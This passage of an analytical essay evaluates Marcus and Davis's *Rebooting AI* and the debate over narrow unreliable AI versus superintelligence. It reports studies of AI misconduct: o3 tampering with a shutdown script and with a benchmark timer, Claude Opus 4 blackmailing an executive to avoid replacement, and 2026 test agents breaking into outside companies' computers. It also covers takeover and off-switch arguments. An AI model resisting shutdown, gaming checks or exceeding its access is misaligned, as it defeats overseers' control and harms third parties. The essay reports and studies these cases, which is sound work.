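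That gap is wider than independent errors would produce. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in 2025 that if an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The ten-to-one gap suggests that the model handles some tasks of a given length dependably and fails repeatedly at others. A user can't tell from a task's length alone which kind it is, a problem close to the brittleness Marcus and Davis complained about.

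Reliability is improving, though. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. Marcus and Davis had written that AI needed to do something completely different, rather than get better at what it already did. On these cyber tasks, at least, getting better at much the same thing has helped a great deal.

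METR's estimates have wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon could have been anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 20. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already measured at least 16 hours. METR also has too few tasks to test for the reliability that Marcus and Davis wanted. It had 228 in January 2026, and by the formula above, a model that passed them all could still fail about 1.3 per cent of similar tasks.

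### Rules and outside audits

Marcus told The Economist in 2019 that a driverless-car company could "put on the road essentially anything they like" and would face lawsuits only afterwards. He exaggerated, since California already required permits. But American federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, against standards that mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lamps. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October, NHTSA proposed removing some requirements for manual controls and dashboard indicators from automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And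 Recall Initiatives* (2026). Neither the audit nor the proposal sets a minimum standard for how well the software must drive.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to what Marcus and Davis asked for. It covers "high-risk" uses, including hiring and many kinds of face recognition. Companies must test these systems before selling them and make them suitably accurate and robust. The law suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Most companies may assess their own systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

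American rules for the most advanced models rely mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not make them hire outside auditors. On 29 September, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers over the summer, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditors will also lack an agreed test of how a model will behave in circumstances its makers haven't tried, a problem Marcus described in 2019.

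## Is unreliable narrow AI a greater danger than superintelligence?

Safety margins, backups and tests protect people from machines that work badly. Marcus and Davis thought far too much attention went to a different fear, held by Bostrom and others, that a machine would do its job too well. When Violante asked Marcus which AI risk worried him most, he said it was that people worried about unlikely scenarios, such as robots taking over the world, instead of working out how to make driverless cars and eldercare robots dependable.

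Marcus and Davis made their case partly in the book and partly in articles and interviews from around the time it came out. It consists of five claims:

1. Today's machines are too limited to take over. In a passage of the book that Turck quotes, "current-day robots struggle to turn doorknobs".
2. Machines show no sign of wanting to. Marcus told The Economist that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have "shown no interest whatsoever in taking over society".
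3. The paperclip story comes from looking at "today's mindless A.I. systems" and extrapolating, as Marcus and Davis wrote in The New York Times.
4. A machine that understood time, space and causality could follow a rule against hurting people. Their example is the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. A system that only calculates correlations "can't conceptualize harm", so it can't follow such a rule.
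5. Fear of superintelligence distracts from present failures. The book compares it to people in the fourteenth century "worrying about traffic accidents" when better hygiene would have helped them much more.

Marcus and Davis accept that some future machines could be dangerous. In the "Trust" chapter, they tell AI scientists to stay far away from systems that could spiral out of control. They want extreme care and close supervision for any research on robots that design and build other robots, because anything that copies itself unchecked multiplies exponentially, like an invasive species. They also write that robots able to alter and improve themselves would expose people to "unknown danger", and that nobody can predict where full self-awareness in robots might lead. They suggest that nobody need worry about machine overlords, provided people are wise along the way. AI companies have since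 begun to use their models to help develop the next ones, which is a supervised version of what the chapter warns about.

### Intelligence and power

Davis had made a fuller case five years earlier in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed in 2015. He thought Bostrom's opening chapters, on how superhuman intelligence might arise, were the best survey of the subject he had seen. His first objection to the later chapters was that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit.

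Bostrom's basic equation shows why this matters:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. If the system does the improving itself, O grows in proportion to I. If R also stays constant, I grows exponentially, and a system that doubles every six months is 1,024 times as intelligent after five years. If instead each improvement makes the next one harder, so that R also grows in proportion to I, growth is linear, and a system that starts at the same rate is only about eight times as intelligent after five years. The conclusion depends almost entirely on R, which nobody has measured. Davis also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity.

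Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that works on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen of the institute's core assumptions, but thought it attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom had said that his equations were only illustrations. In Bensinger's view, the argument requires that a machine that programs better can build one that programs better still, and that other abilities improve along with programming, but it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

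Davis next objected that more intelligence does not necessarily bring more power. Brains grew much larger during evolution before humans appeared, without giving animals much control over the world. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. He also doubted that a machine could outwit eight billion people who objected to being enslaved or exterminated. Bensinger answered that a machine would not have to be all-powerful, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful themselves.

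They also disagreed about speed. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower will reach the same result if its owners wait ten times as long. Bensinger thought that saving time was the danger. Bostrom had argued that a machine could physically think a million times faster than a brain, and at that rate it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

Bensinger conceded in a footnote that some discoveries need a particle accelerator, which somebody has to build. Such physical work can greatly limit the benefit of faster thinking. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of building and experiment, a millionfold speed-up in thinking reduces the nine years to about five minutes but leaves the one year unchanged. The whole project goes about ten times faster, which is a huge advantage but far less than a millionfold. The speed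 argument is therefore strongest for work that is almost entirely thinking and typing, such as mathematics, writing software and breaking into computers.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview, Davis said that if you put a modern genius into a Neolithic village, the villagers can kill him, however much he knows. Bensinger had imagined someone going back a thousand years with all the knowledge and technology of the twenty-first century, who might well come to dominate. The two stories don't conflict, because Davis's traveller brings no technology with him. Which traveller an AI system would resemble depends on what people connect it to. In 2014 Davis wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control the power grid and nuclear weapons, with protection against sabotage by AI. He told AI Impacts that the insecurity of household devices on the internet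 was one of his "bugaboos". An AI system that can write software and reach those devices would have tools that Davis's traveller lacks.

### The off switch

Davis thought people would always have a simple remedy: any machine that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch that it cannot block. He considered this "very easily done" because people build the machine. They could hide a device inside the robot that, on a signal, cuts the power or sets off a small grenade. By 2019 he had added two exceptions. Turning a machine off may be too disruptive if it runs something like the power grid, and a malicious designer may leave out the switch.

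In 2025 Palisade Research tested a much weaker arrangement. Its researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 tampered with the shutdown program to keep working. When the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the program in 7 of 100 runs.

Davis had specified a switch out of the machine's reach, whereas o3's was a file it could edit, so this result does not refute him. It does show that this condition matters, and that a system may interfere with a switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Shutting down would have stopped o3 from finishing its problems, which is enough to explain the interference. It is also easier to keep a switch out of reach of a robot than of a program that can copy itself to other computers.

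### Knowing what harm is

Bostrom thought that giving a machine good values would be extraordinarily difficult, because every definition would ultimately have to be expressed as operations on a computer's memory. Davis replied that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumed somebody would solve. Davis called understanding ethics as people understand it "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine would need that understanding anyway to follow a story or manipulate people, and he could not see what technical difficulty would then remain in getting it to behave accordingly.

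Davis suggested a minimal rule. The designers choose a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine can't influence their opinions, and instruct the machine: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The rule would be useless for everyday decisions, but a machine that kept to it would not exterminate or enslave anyone. Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to search for a better morality than ours. Davis found this very dangerous, since the better morality might call for replacing us with a worthier species. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine that kept to the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

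MIRI's central objection was that a machine can understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Bensinger thought programmers could not easily leave the problem to the machine. They can tell whether a program is getting better at recognizing pictures, but people disagree about ethics, and a machine that claims to have worked out what we value may not be honest about it. He liked the idea of using the dead, but somebody would still have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, or trust the machine to do so.

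A standard model of decision-making makes the objection precise. An idealized machine chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes the action, and U(o) is how much the machine values that outcome. Common sense improves P but doesn't change U, which comes from the designers or from training. Suppose a machine can either fill an order for 1,000 paperclips and stop, or seize a steelworks, injure the people there and make a million. If U counts only paperclips, the machine will seize the steelworks even if it foresees every injury.

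Bostrom's paperclip machine understands people perfectly well but gives their welfare no weight, so the scenario does not depend on the machine being mindless. The Times article's treatment of the scenario is weakest on this point, and Davis repeated the mistake in 2019 when he told AI Impacts that an AI with common sense would realize "there's no point in turning the world into paperclips". Whether there is a point for the machine, rather than for us, depends on its utility function, U.

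Marcus and Davis's claim about Asimov's law is more careful, and it still holds. They wrote only that a system with the right concepts could be programmed to follow the law. In terms of the formula, the law rules out every action that is likely to injure someone before the machine compares the rest. The machine must understand what counts as an injury to apply the law, but it must also treat the law as binding, and understanding alone doesn't ensure that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Asimov's robot stories were about how such rules go wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world's economy quietly take control of it from people, because that is how they can best prevent harm. Davis would answer that nobody has to solve ethics, only to keep machines from doing "spectacularly foolish and evil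 things".

Davis has turned out to be largely right about how easily AI can understand ethics. Language models picked up moral concepts from ordinary text, without anyone having to define "cruelty" in terms of memory registers. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas slightly above those of The New York Times' ethics columnist.

Getting models to act on what they understand has been much harder. In June 2025 METR described tests in which o3 was supposed to make programs run faster but sometimes tampered with the timer instead. When METR asked it afterwards whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times. In a study Anthropic published the same month, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace Claude Opus 4 and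 that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and some of the models in the study wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unethical. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people's safety or use personal matters as leverage, roughly the kind of rule Marcus and Davis had in mind, the blackmail rate fell to about 37 per cent.

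Lynch and colleagues designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models behave like this in ordinary use, where they usually decline to hurt people. But Marcus and Davis called a rule that holds only most of the time inadequate when they described the robustness gap. And o3 understood the user's intention well enough to report that it had gone against it, even if a defender of the book could argue that these models lack the deep understanding Marcus and Davis wanted.

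### Claims with a date

Marcus and Davis were right that the machines of 2019 could not take over anything. Household robots are still clumsy, as the demonstrations of NEO suggest. But a program can do damage over a network without being able to turn a doorknob, and Bostrom had given no date for his superintelligence. He was writing about machines that did not exist, so the failings of existing machines were evidence about how soon the problem would arrive, not about how serious it would be.

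The remark about calculators has a similar limit, because a calculator does only the sum in front of it. A program that pursues a goal over many steps may seek money, access or computing power, even without anything like ambition, because these help with almost any goal. MIRI's reply draws on this idea of Bostrom's, which he named instrumental convergence. Marcus did qualify his remark, saying that calculators had shown no interest "thus far" and that we would stay in charge "unless something fundamental changes".

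In the AI Impacts interview, Davis gave a less than 1% chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years. He also said he would be surprised if AI matched people in all areas within 50 years. He thought misuse by people was a much more likely threat, and almost every danger he took seriously required either a malicious person or a careless designer.

He also said that two things would change his mind. The first was startling progress on understanding, such as a program that could read a basic story or watch a film and answer questions about it. Chatbots now routinely do this with stories, though not perfectly. The second was evidence that certain kinds of AI system inherently develop purposes of their own, which he considered "wildly unlikely" but not unimaginable. The tests with o3 and Claude Opus 4 are some evidence of this, but the behaviour appeared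 in particular situations and varied a lot between models, so "inherently" would be too strong. Even so, one in a hundred now looks too low by his own standards.

### Traffic accidents in the fourteenth century

The argument that superintelligence is a distraction depends on a forecast of when it will arrive. People in the fourteenth century would have done better to worry about hygiene than about cars, because cars were more than 500 years away and nobody in 1350 could have done anything useful about them. Marcus and Davis are right about priorities if superintelligence is that distant. But if it is 20 years away, we are more like somebody in 1890, who might have thought about roads.

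It also assumes one worry crowds out the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Most people cared more about these immediate harms throughout. The experiments measured opinion, however, and Marcus and Davis may have a better case about research money and lawmakers' time, which are scarcer than concern.

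Some researchers saw the two dangers as one problem. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, a month after *Rebooting AI*. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, took it as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Russell blames both present failures and future dangers on engineers giving machines fixed goals that leave out things people care about. A news feed that maximizes clicks can spread outrage today for the same reason that a far more capable machine might do something worse. Davis told AI Impacts that Russell's remedy, machines that are uncertain about what people want, was "too clever by half". He preferred ordinary engineering for accidents and politics for misuse.

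Even Davis accepted in his 2014 review that general AI was "potentially dangerous". He had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence, like the guidelines biologists adopted for recombinant DNA. Such rules did not worry him because he expected them to have no effect on research for the foreseeable future.

### From the pause letter to *If Anyone Builds It*

Marcus had once raised a worry similar to the paperclip scenario. In "Moral Machines", a 2012 essay for The New Yorker, he wrote that an all-powerful computer instructed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked this scenario in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, arguing that a person who proposed it would seem insane, so it was strange to call a machine that did so superintelligent. Davis later made much the same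 argument about common sense and paperclips.

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* reports 30,000 signatures by April, including those of Bengio, Musk and Russell. Marcus explained that month that he still thought language models had little to do with superintelligence. He was worried about mediocre, unreliable AI that companies were connecting to everything. His 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, makes the same argument. According to Publishers Weekly's *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argues that the technology is dangerous as well as incapable of understanding its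 own text, and gives the example of ChatGPT telling him that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers.

Marcus conceded more in 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Times Literary Supplement. The book, published that September, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In the review, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Marcus agreed that nobody could rule out AI going rogue. He also agreed that the alignment problem, making machines behave in ways compatible with human interests, was very important, very hard and unsolved. He wrote that superintelligence might come relatively soon and could be dangerous, and that the short-term benefits of AI might not be worth the long-term risks. It is hard to imagine either of the last two claims in *Rebooting AI*.

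Marcus still rejected the book's conclusion. He denied that a machine smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them, and pointed out that existing systems had shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a machine to destroy people out of indifference, not malice, much as people destroy things in their way. Marcus also thought that people might win a conflict with the machine. Mowshowitz disagreed, but added that even a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build it.

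Marcus's other complaint was statistical. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that makes biological weapons, blackmails whoever is in its way and escapes notice throughout, and he argued that a string of improbable steps has very long odds. Suppose that there are four steps, each with a 30 per cent chance. Then all four succeed with probability

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. Mowshowitz answered that the machine in the book tries many routes and keeps backup plans. If it has five independent ways to attempt each step, the chance of getting through a step is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and the chance of getting through all four is about 48 per cent. Neither figure estimates anything real, and the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert people and make the next harder. The disagreement is really about how people would respond to the first warning. Marcus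 expected them to fight back, and Mowshowitz doubted that they would even turn off the servers.

In his newsletter post *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus summed up his advice to readers as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He had been closer to dismissing the danger from superintelligence in 2019.

### The break-ins of 2026

While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests that were set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency.

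Much about these events fits *Rebooting AI*. The agents were unreliable tools in the sense that they did things their makers did not want. The tests failed to contain them, but better isolation would have. Davis had told AI Impacts that AI doing the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design" was a very large problem, and that the solution was to design for failure.

But the agents failed differently from the book's examples. The Tesla in Culver City hit a fire truck because it could not do its job, whereas breaking into a company takes skill and many correct steps. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. That is a limited goal, and breaking into somebody else's computers was useful for it. This is a small-scale version of the pattern Bostrom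 predicted, though there is no sign of malice or a wish to take over, and people stopped the agents.

Whether more common sense would have prevented the break-ins depends on what the agents thought they were doing. If they believed the outside computers were part of the exercise, they misunderstood their situation, and Marcus and Davis's remedy is the right one. If they recognized that the computers belonged to someone else and continued anyway, a better understanding of the world would only have made them better at breaking in. An agent attacking a real company during a wrongly configured test could easily have believed the company was part of the exercise. Misunderstanding is a weaker excuse for an agent that goes looking for the scoring system, because it has understood the test fairly well.

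The agents of 2026 work across many tasks, make mistakes that a careful person would not, and can still do serious damage while pursuing a goal someone gave them. They fit neither side of the choice as it stood in 2019, between narrow machines that blunder and a superintelligence that outwits everyone. Marcus and Davis were right that a machine can be dangerous without being superintelligent, but they expected the danger to come from incompetence, and in July much of it came from the agents' skill.

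## How did reviewers and researchers receive the book?

The first reviewers of *Rebooting AI* judged it against the voice assistants, search tools and driving systems of its time, and most thought Marcus and Davis had described those systems accurately. They were much less sure about the book's proposals. One reviewer found them sound but conventional, another thought no engineer could ever make them work, and a leading machine-learning researcher complained that they contained nothing to test.

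### The names on the jacket

Before publication, Marcus and Davis put a page of advance praise on the book's website, under the words "by people who have actually read the book!" Publishers ask for endorsements like these and print only the favourable ones, so the page shows who was willing to be associated with the book, but not how readers in general received it.

Two of the book's endorsers had close ties to Marcus. Steven Pinker, who supervised his doctorate, wrote that the book pointed the way to systems that are "less A and more I". Rodney Brooks, his business partner at Robust.AI, called it a "welcome antidote to the hype". The linguist Noam Chomsky praised its "critical but sympathetic perspective". Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, liked its vision of machines that could do more than play games and recommend films.

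Two of the endorsements that Marcus and Davis collected carry more weight because they came from AI researchers without such obvious ties. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who had written an enthusiastic book about machine learning, thought they had said aloud "what so many AI experts are really thinking". Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose question-answering model gets two of four questions wrong in the chapter on reading, but he still recommended the book to people who planned to read only one on AI. Neither said anything specific about hybrid systems. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson came closest to endorsing that remedy when he wrote that the book offered "a compelling path" to AI that people could trust.

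### Press reviews

Ben Dickson reviewed the book for the technology site TechTalks on 7 October 2019 and called it "a much-needed reality check". He mostly retold the chapters on reading and household robots and accepted their argument. He wrote that even the most sophisticated algorithm would struggle to work out that Elsie's aunt was the one who didn't answer the phone. This was already doubtful, since Vid Kocijan's program could by then resolve most pronouns of this kind. A reader commented below the review that Marcus and Davis had not kept up with research, and that networks would eventually manipulate symbols using vectors. Bengio took much the same position on symbols in his debate with Marcus two months later.

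The New York Journal of Books began its review with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The reviewer wrote that the book would "diminish your hopes and fears".

The science writer Philip Ball had more reservations. In March 2020 he discussed the book alongside Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* and the neuroscientist Christof Koch's *The Feeling of Life Itself*. The British magazine Prospect printed his essay as *Android dreams*. The online version, *The AI delusion*, calls Marcus and Davis's suggestions "all very sound" but not especially iconoclastic, because companies such as IBM were already exploring many of them.

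Ball also asked what it would mean for a machine to understand a story. He doubted that "human-level" intelligence means anything for a machine that isn't conscious of itself. Koch argues that computers built from today's kind of chip can never be conscious, however powerful. Marcus and Davis don't have to settle that question, because a machine might build cognitive models and reason over them without feeling anything. Koch separates intelligence from consciousness, so his theory doesn't rule out an unconscious robot that can clear a table.

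Paul Taylor, who works on medical computing, was harder on the symbolic half of the proposal. His essay *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* in the London Review of Books (January 2021) calls *Rebooting AI* "a rallying cry to those who still believe in the old religion", meaning symbolic AI. That is a little unfair, because Marcus and Davis want neural networks to do much of the learning. But Taylor had seen the difficulty with symbolic AI first-hand. One standard medical vocabulary classes arteries as soft tissue. A program that reasons correctly from it will conclude that a bulge in the body's main artery is a soft-tissue disorder, which feels out of place.

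Taylor used an example from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith to explain the problem with symbolic reasoning. On a map of Georgian Bay in Ontario, every island has a clear outline. An aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it hard to say where an island ends or even how many there are. Logic works on the map, but an AI system has to make the map from the photograph. Marcus had admitted a version of this gap when he wrote that nobody had automated the building of cognitive models. Taylor found it "hard to accept" that symbolic reasoning was the only way forward after decades of failure. He correctly expected the next advances to come from neural networks, if only because so many people were working on them.

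### Meverel and the objection from Dreyfus

Meverel thought Marcus and Davis were right about current AI but much too hopeful about the kind they wanted to build. His review in The University Bookman describes Musk's July 2021 tweet as recent, so he was writing almost two years after the book came out. He agreed that no existing program could explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, and he added that no program ever would.

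Meverel began with the facts that a reader of *Farmer Boy* has to supply, such as that people often carry wallets in their pockets. Each of these facts depends on perhaps thousands of others, about space, money and what people fail to notice. He objected to the idea of giving a machine all of them, because most of the concepts involved have no exact boundaries. Intelligent people can disagree about whether buying someone a martini on their birthday counts as a birthday party, and neither side can force the other to agree, as a mathematician can with a proof. A program, however, is meant to give a consistent output for a given input. Meverel concluded that nobody can program intelligence, because so much of it consists of judgements like this one.

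Meverel thought housework raised the same problem. A robot maid has to recognize a mess, but what counts as a mess depends on what a tidy room would look like, which depends on everything people might want to do in the room. The robot therefore needs an implicit understanding of human life as a whole. Meverel disagreed most deeply with Marcus and Davis about how people have this understanding. He denied that we perceive the world by building a model of it out of explicit facts. If he is right, adding cognitive models to a neural network will not produce understanding, and the hybrid will fail like the other approaches.

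Meverel took this view from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began attacking symbolic AI in the 1960s. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people deal with the world mostly through skill and habit. Someone making tea, for example, reaches for the kettle without consulting any beliefs about kettles. Dreyfus also argued that any rule requires judgement about when to apply it, and that if a second rule supplies that judgement, it will need a third. Meverel wrote that Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* "remains unrefuted".

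Marcus and Davis have a good answer to part of this, since they never claimed that thought consists entirely of explicit rules. Marcus's best guess, in Nautilus, was that some parts of any generally intelligent system would map onto symbols and others would not. In a hybrid robot, a neural network could learn to recognize messes from labelled examples. It might give a half-built toy railway on the carpet a 70 per cent chance of being a mess, and a symbolic rule could then keep the robot from disturbing anything that somebody is still using. Marcus and Davis had also considered vague concepts. One of Meverel's examples, whether the Soviet invasion of Finland was part of the Second World War, comes from their book.

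Disagreement between people isn't a serious obstacle either. If there is no single right answer about the martini, a machine only has to answer about as sensibly as a person would, and its input can include the circumstances. Marcus told The Economist that "no physical law" rules out machines with minds as powerful as ours. That is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence can never be engineered, but it doesn't show that cognitive models are the way to do it.

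Later AI systems have raised problems for both sides. Meverel wrote that algorithms "can't even touch" an exchange as ordinary as asking how someone's day is going and hearing that it's going great. Chatbots now manage this easily, though nobody gave them a definition of "great". Their engineers specified exactly how to adjust the weights but wrote no rules about parties or messes, so engineering this kind of competence doesn't require first turning thought into explicit rules. This seems to favor Dreyfus's doubts about explicit facts over Marcus and Davis's confidence in them. But Dreyfus also suspected that a neural network would require a body and needs like ours to generalize as we do, and chatbots have neither.

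### Complaints from machine-learning researchers

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University helped to invent attention, the mechanism that transformers rely on. He wrote *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis* to balance the praise from Chomsky, Pinker and Kasparov with the view of someone in the field. He admitted that he knew Marcus and Davis and had only skimmed the book on a flight.

Cho sorted the failures described in the book by who had found them. Machine-learning researchers had reported many of them first, and he thought the book wrongly implied that the field was ignoring its own weaknesses. Most of the best-known examples did come from within the field, including those from Jia and Liang and from the team that reported the overturned school bus. His complaint is about credit, though, and doesn't cast doubt on the failures themselves.

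Marcus and Davis had found the other failures themselves by trying out products and demonstrations. Cho found some of these refreshing, but he was uneasy about a scientific argument that rested on "a few manually selected examples". Marcus thought some errors were more informative than a percentage, because they reveal what a system lacks. He called the school bus "a revealing mistake", since a network that understood snowplows would have looked for a plow. The reworded Judas questions, for example, did expose a real fault in Google's search tool. But a handful of failures can't show how often a system goes wrong, let alone what the next system will be unable to do. The totals in Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 tests a year later were unreliable for the same reason.

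Cho objected mainly that the book offers no "clear, verified" way to reboot AI, or even a verifiable one. He noticed how often Marcus and Davis wrote that a general AI "seems to" need something or "will need to" have it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi had recently told him about her work on teaching machines common sense, and he found that more convincing than the book. He liked the closing discussion of trust, and said he would recommend the book to his parents but not to AI researchers.

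Marcus had already heard harsher versions of these complaints. Two days after he posted his 2018 paper on the limits of deep learning, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called it a "disappointing article". According to The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works*, Dietterich objected that Marcus barely addressed successes such as translation and played down others, such as image recognition. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that Dietterich also said deep learning translated better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced. Marcus and Davis are more generous about translation in the book than Marcus was in the paper, and grant that the translations were amazing.

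LeCun agreed with Dietterich and said Marcus's paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. This was unfair, because one of them was to work more on unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and LeCun had been urging the same thing for years. LeCun had a better case when he suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs a person to label every example. *Rebooting AI* makes a similar mistake in its chapter on reading by overlooking what a network can learn from unlabelled text.

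The dispute resumed in November 2018, after Bengio told MIT Technology Review that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted that he had been saying something like this since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher thanked in Marcus's paper for detailed comments, replied that "saying it louder" was not the same as saying it first. He thought the computer scientist Judea Pearl had explained the limits of fitting curves to data earlier and more rigorously. LeCun told Marcus to stop making a career of criticizing deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. He then conceded that critics don't need an alternative, but said they can't take credit for solving a problem unless they propose a solution.

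Marcus answered at length in Nautilus. He said he didn't hate deep learning, had used it at his own company and would use it again. But he did hate the idea that it had no demonstrable limits. As evidence that people believed this, he cited Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu. Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could already do, or would soon be able to do, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. When Dietterich pointed out that nobody had proved any limits, Marcus agreed, but said there was plenty of evidence for them in reasoning and language.

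In *Deep Learning, Part 1* (2019), an amused former professor who worked for the software company BigML wrote that LeCun and Marcus were often talking past each other, and that LeCun basically agreed with Marcus's ideas "in a way that’s unsatisfying for Marcus". This seems right about the field in 2018. LeCun himself had said that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. Dreyfus's opponents in the 1960s had thought that human-level AI was near, whereas many of Marcus's opponents thought it was far off and resented the suggestion that they didn't know this. They did disagree with Marcus about whether better neural networks could reach human-level AI without symbolic machinery, but neither side could test that at the time.

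Marcus remembered hostility going back much further. In the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that a reviewer in the 1990s had called his work on the identity function a "terrorist attack" on neural networks, and that this had delayed its publication. He thought the field's leaders were still bitter about the years when other researchers had ignored them.

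### Later use

Marcus's 2018 paper seems to have been used more in teaching and technical argument than the book was. *All problems are not solved*, a 2018 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, cited the paper against the belief that deep learning could solve every problem. Slides from Arizona State University in 2022 went through the paper's ten points one by one. They emphasize that Marcus's counterexamples were not very different from the training data, which makes the failures more telling. But they note that other kinds of model also have trouble with transfer, and that image networks can often be reused in a new field after some retraining.

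The book lacks the paper's numbered list, which is easy to teach and to argue with, and it didn't give researchers a scored test to run on new models, as Davis had with the Winograd schemas. Its proposals reached researchers mainly through later articles, in which Marcus and Davis shortened the lessons from the human mind and Marcus turned the hybrid design into a research programme. General readers kept discovering the book after ChatGPT appeared. Meyer (2023) recommended it that February in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a review for getAbstract, calling it a "wide-ranging, readable refutation of myths" about AI.

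Cho had wondered what AI safety researchers would make of the chapter on trust, but they appear to have written very little about it. MIRI had answered Davis's review of Bostrom in detail in 2015, but *Rebooting AI* drew no comparable reply. In autumn 2019, safety researchers were discussing a different book on AI risk, Russell's *Human Compatible*.
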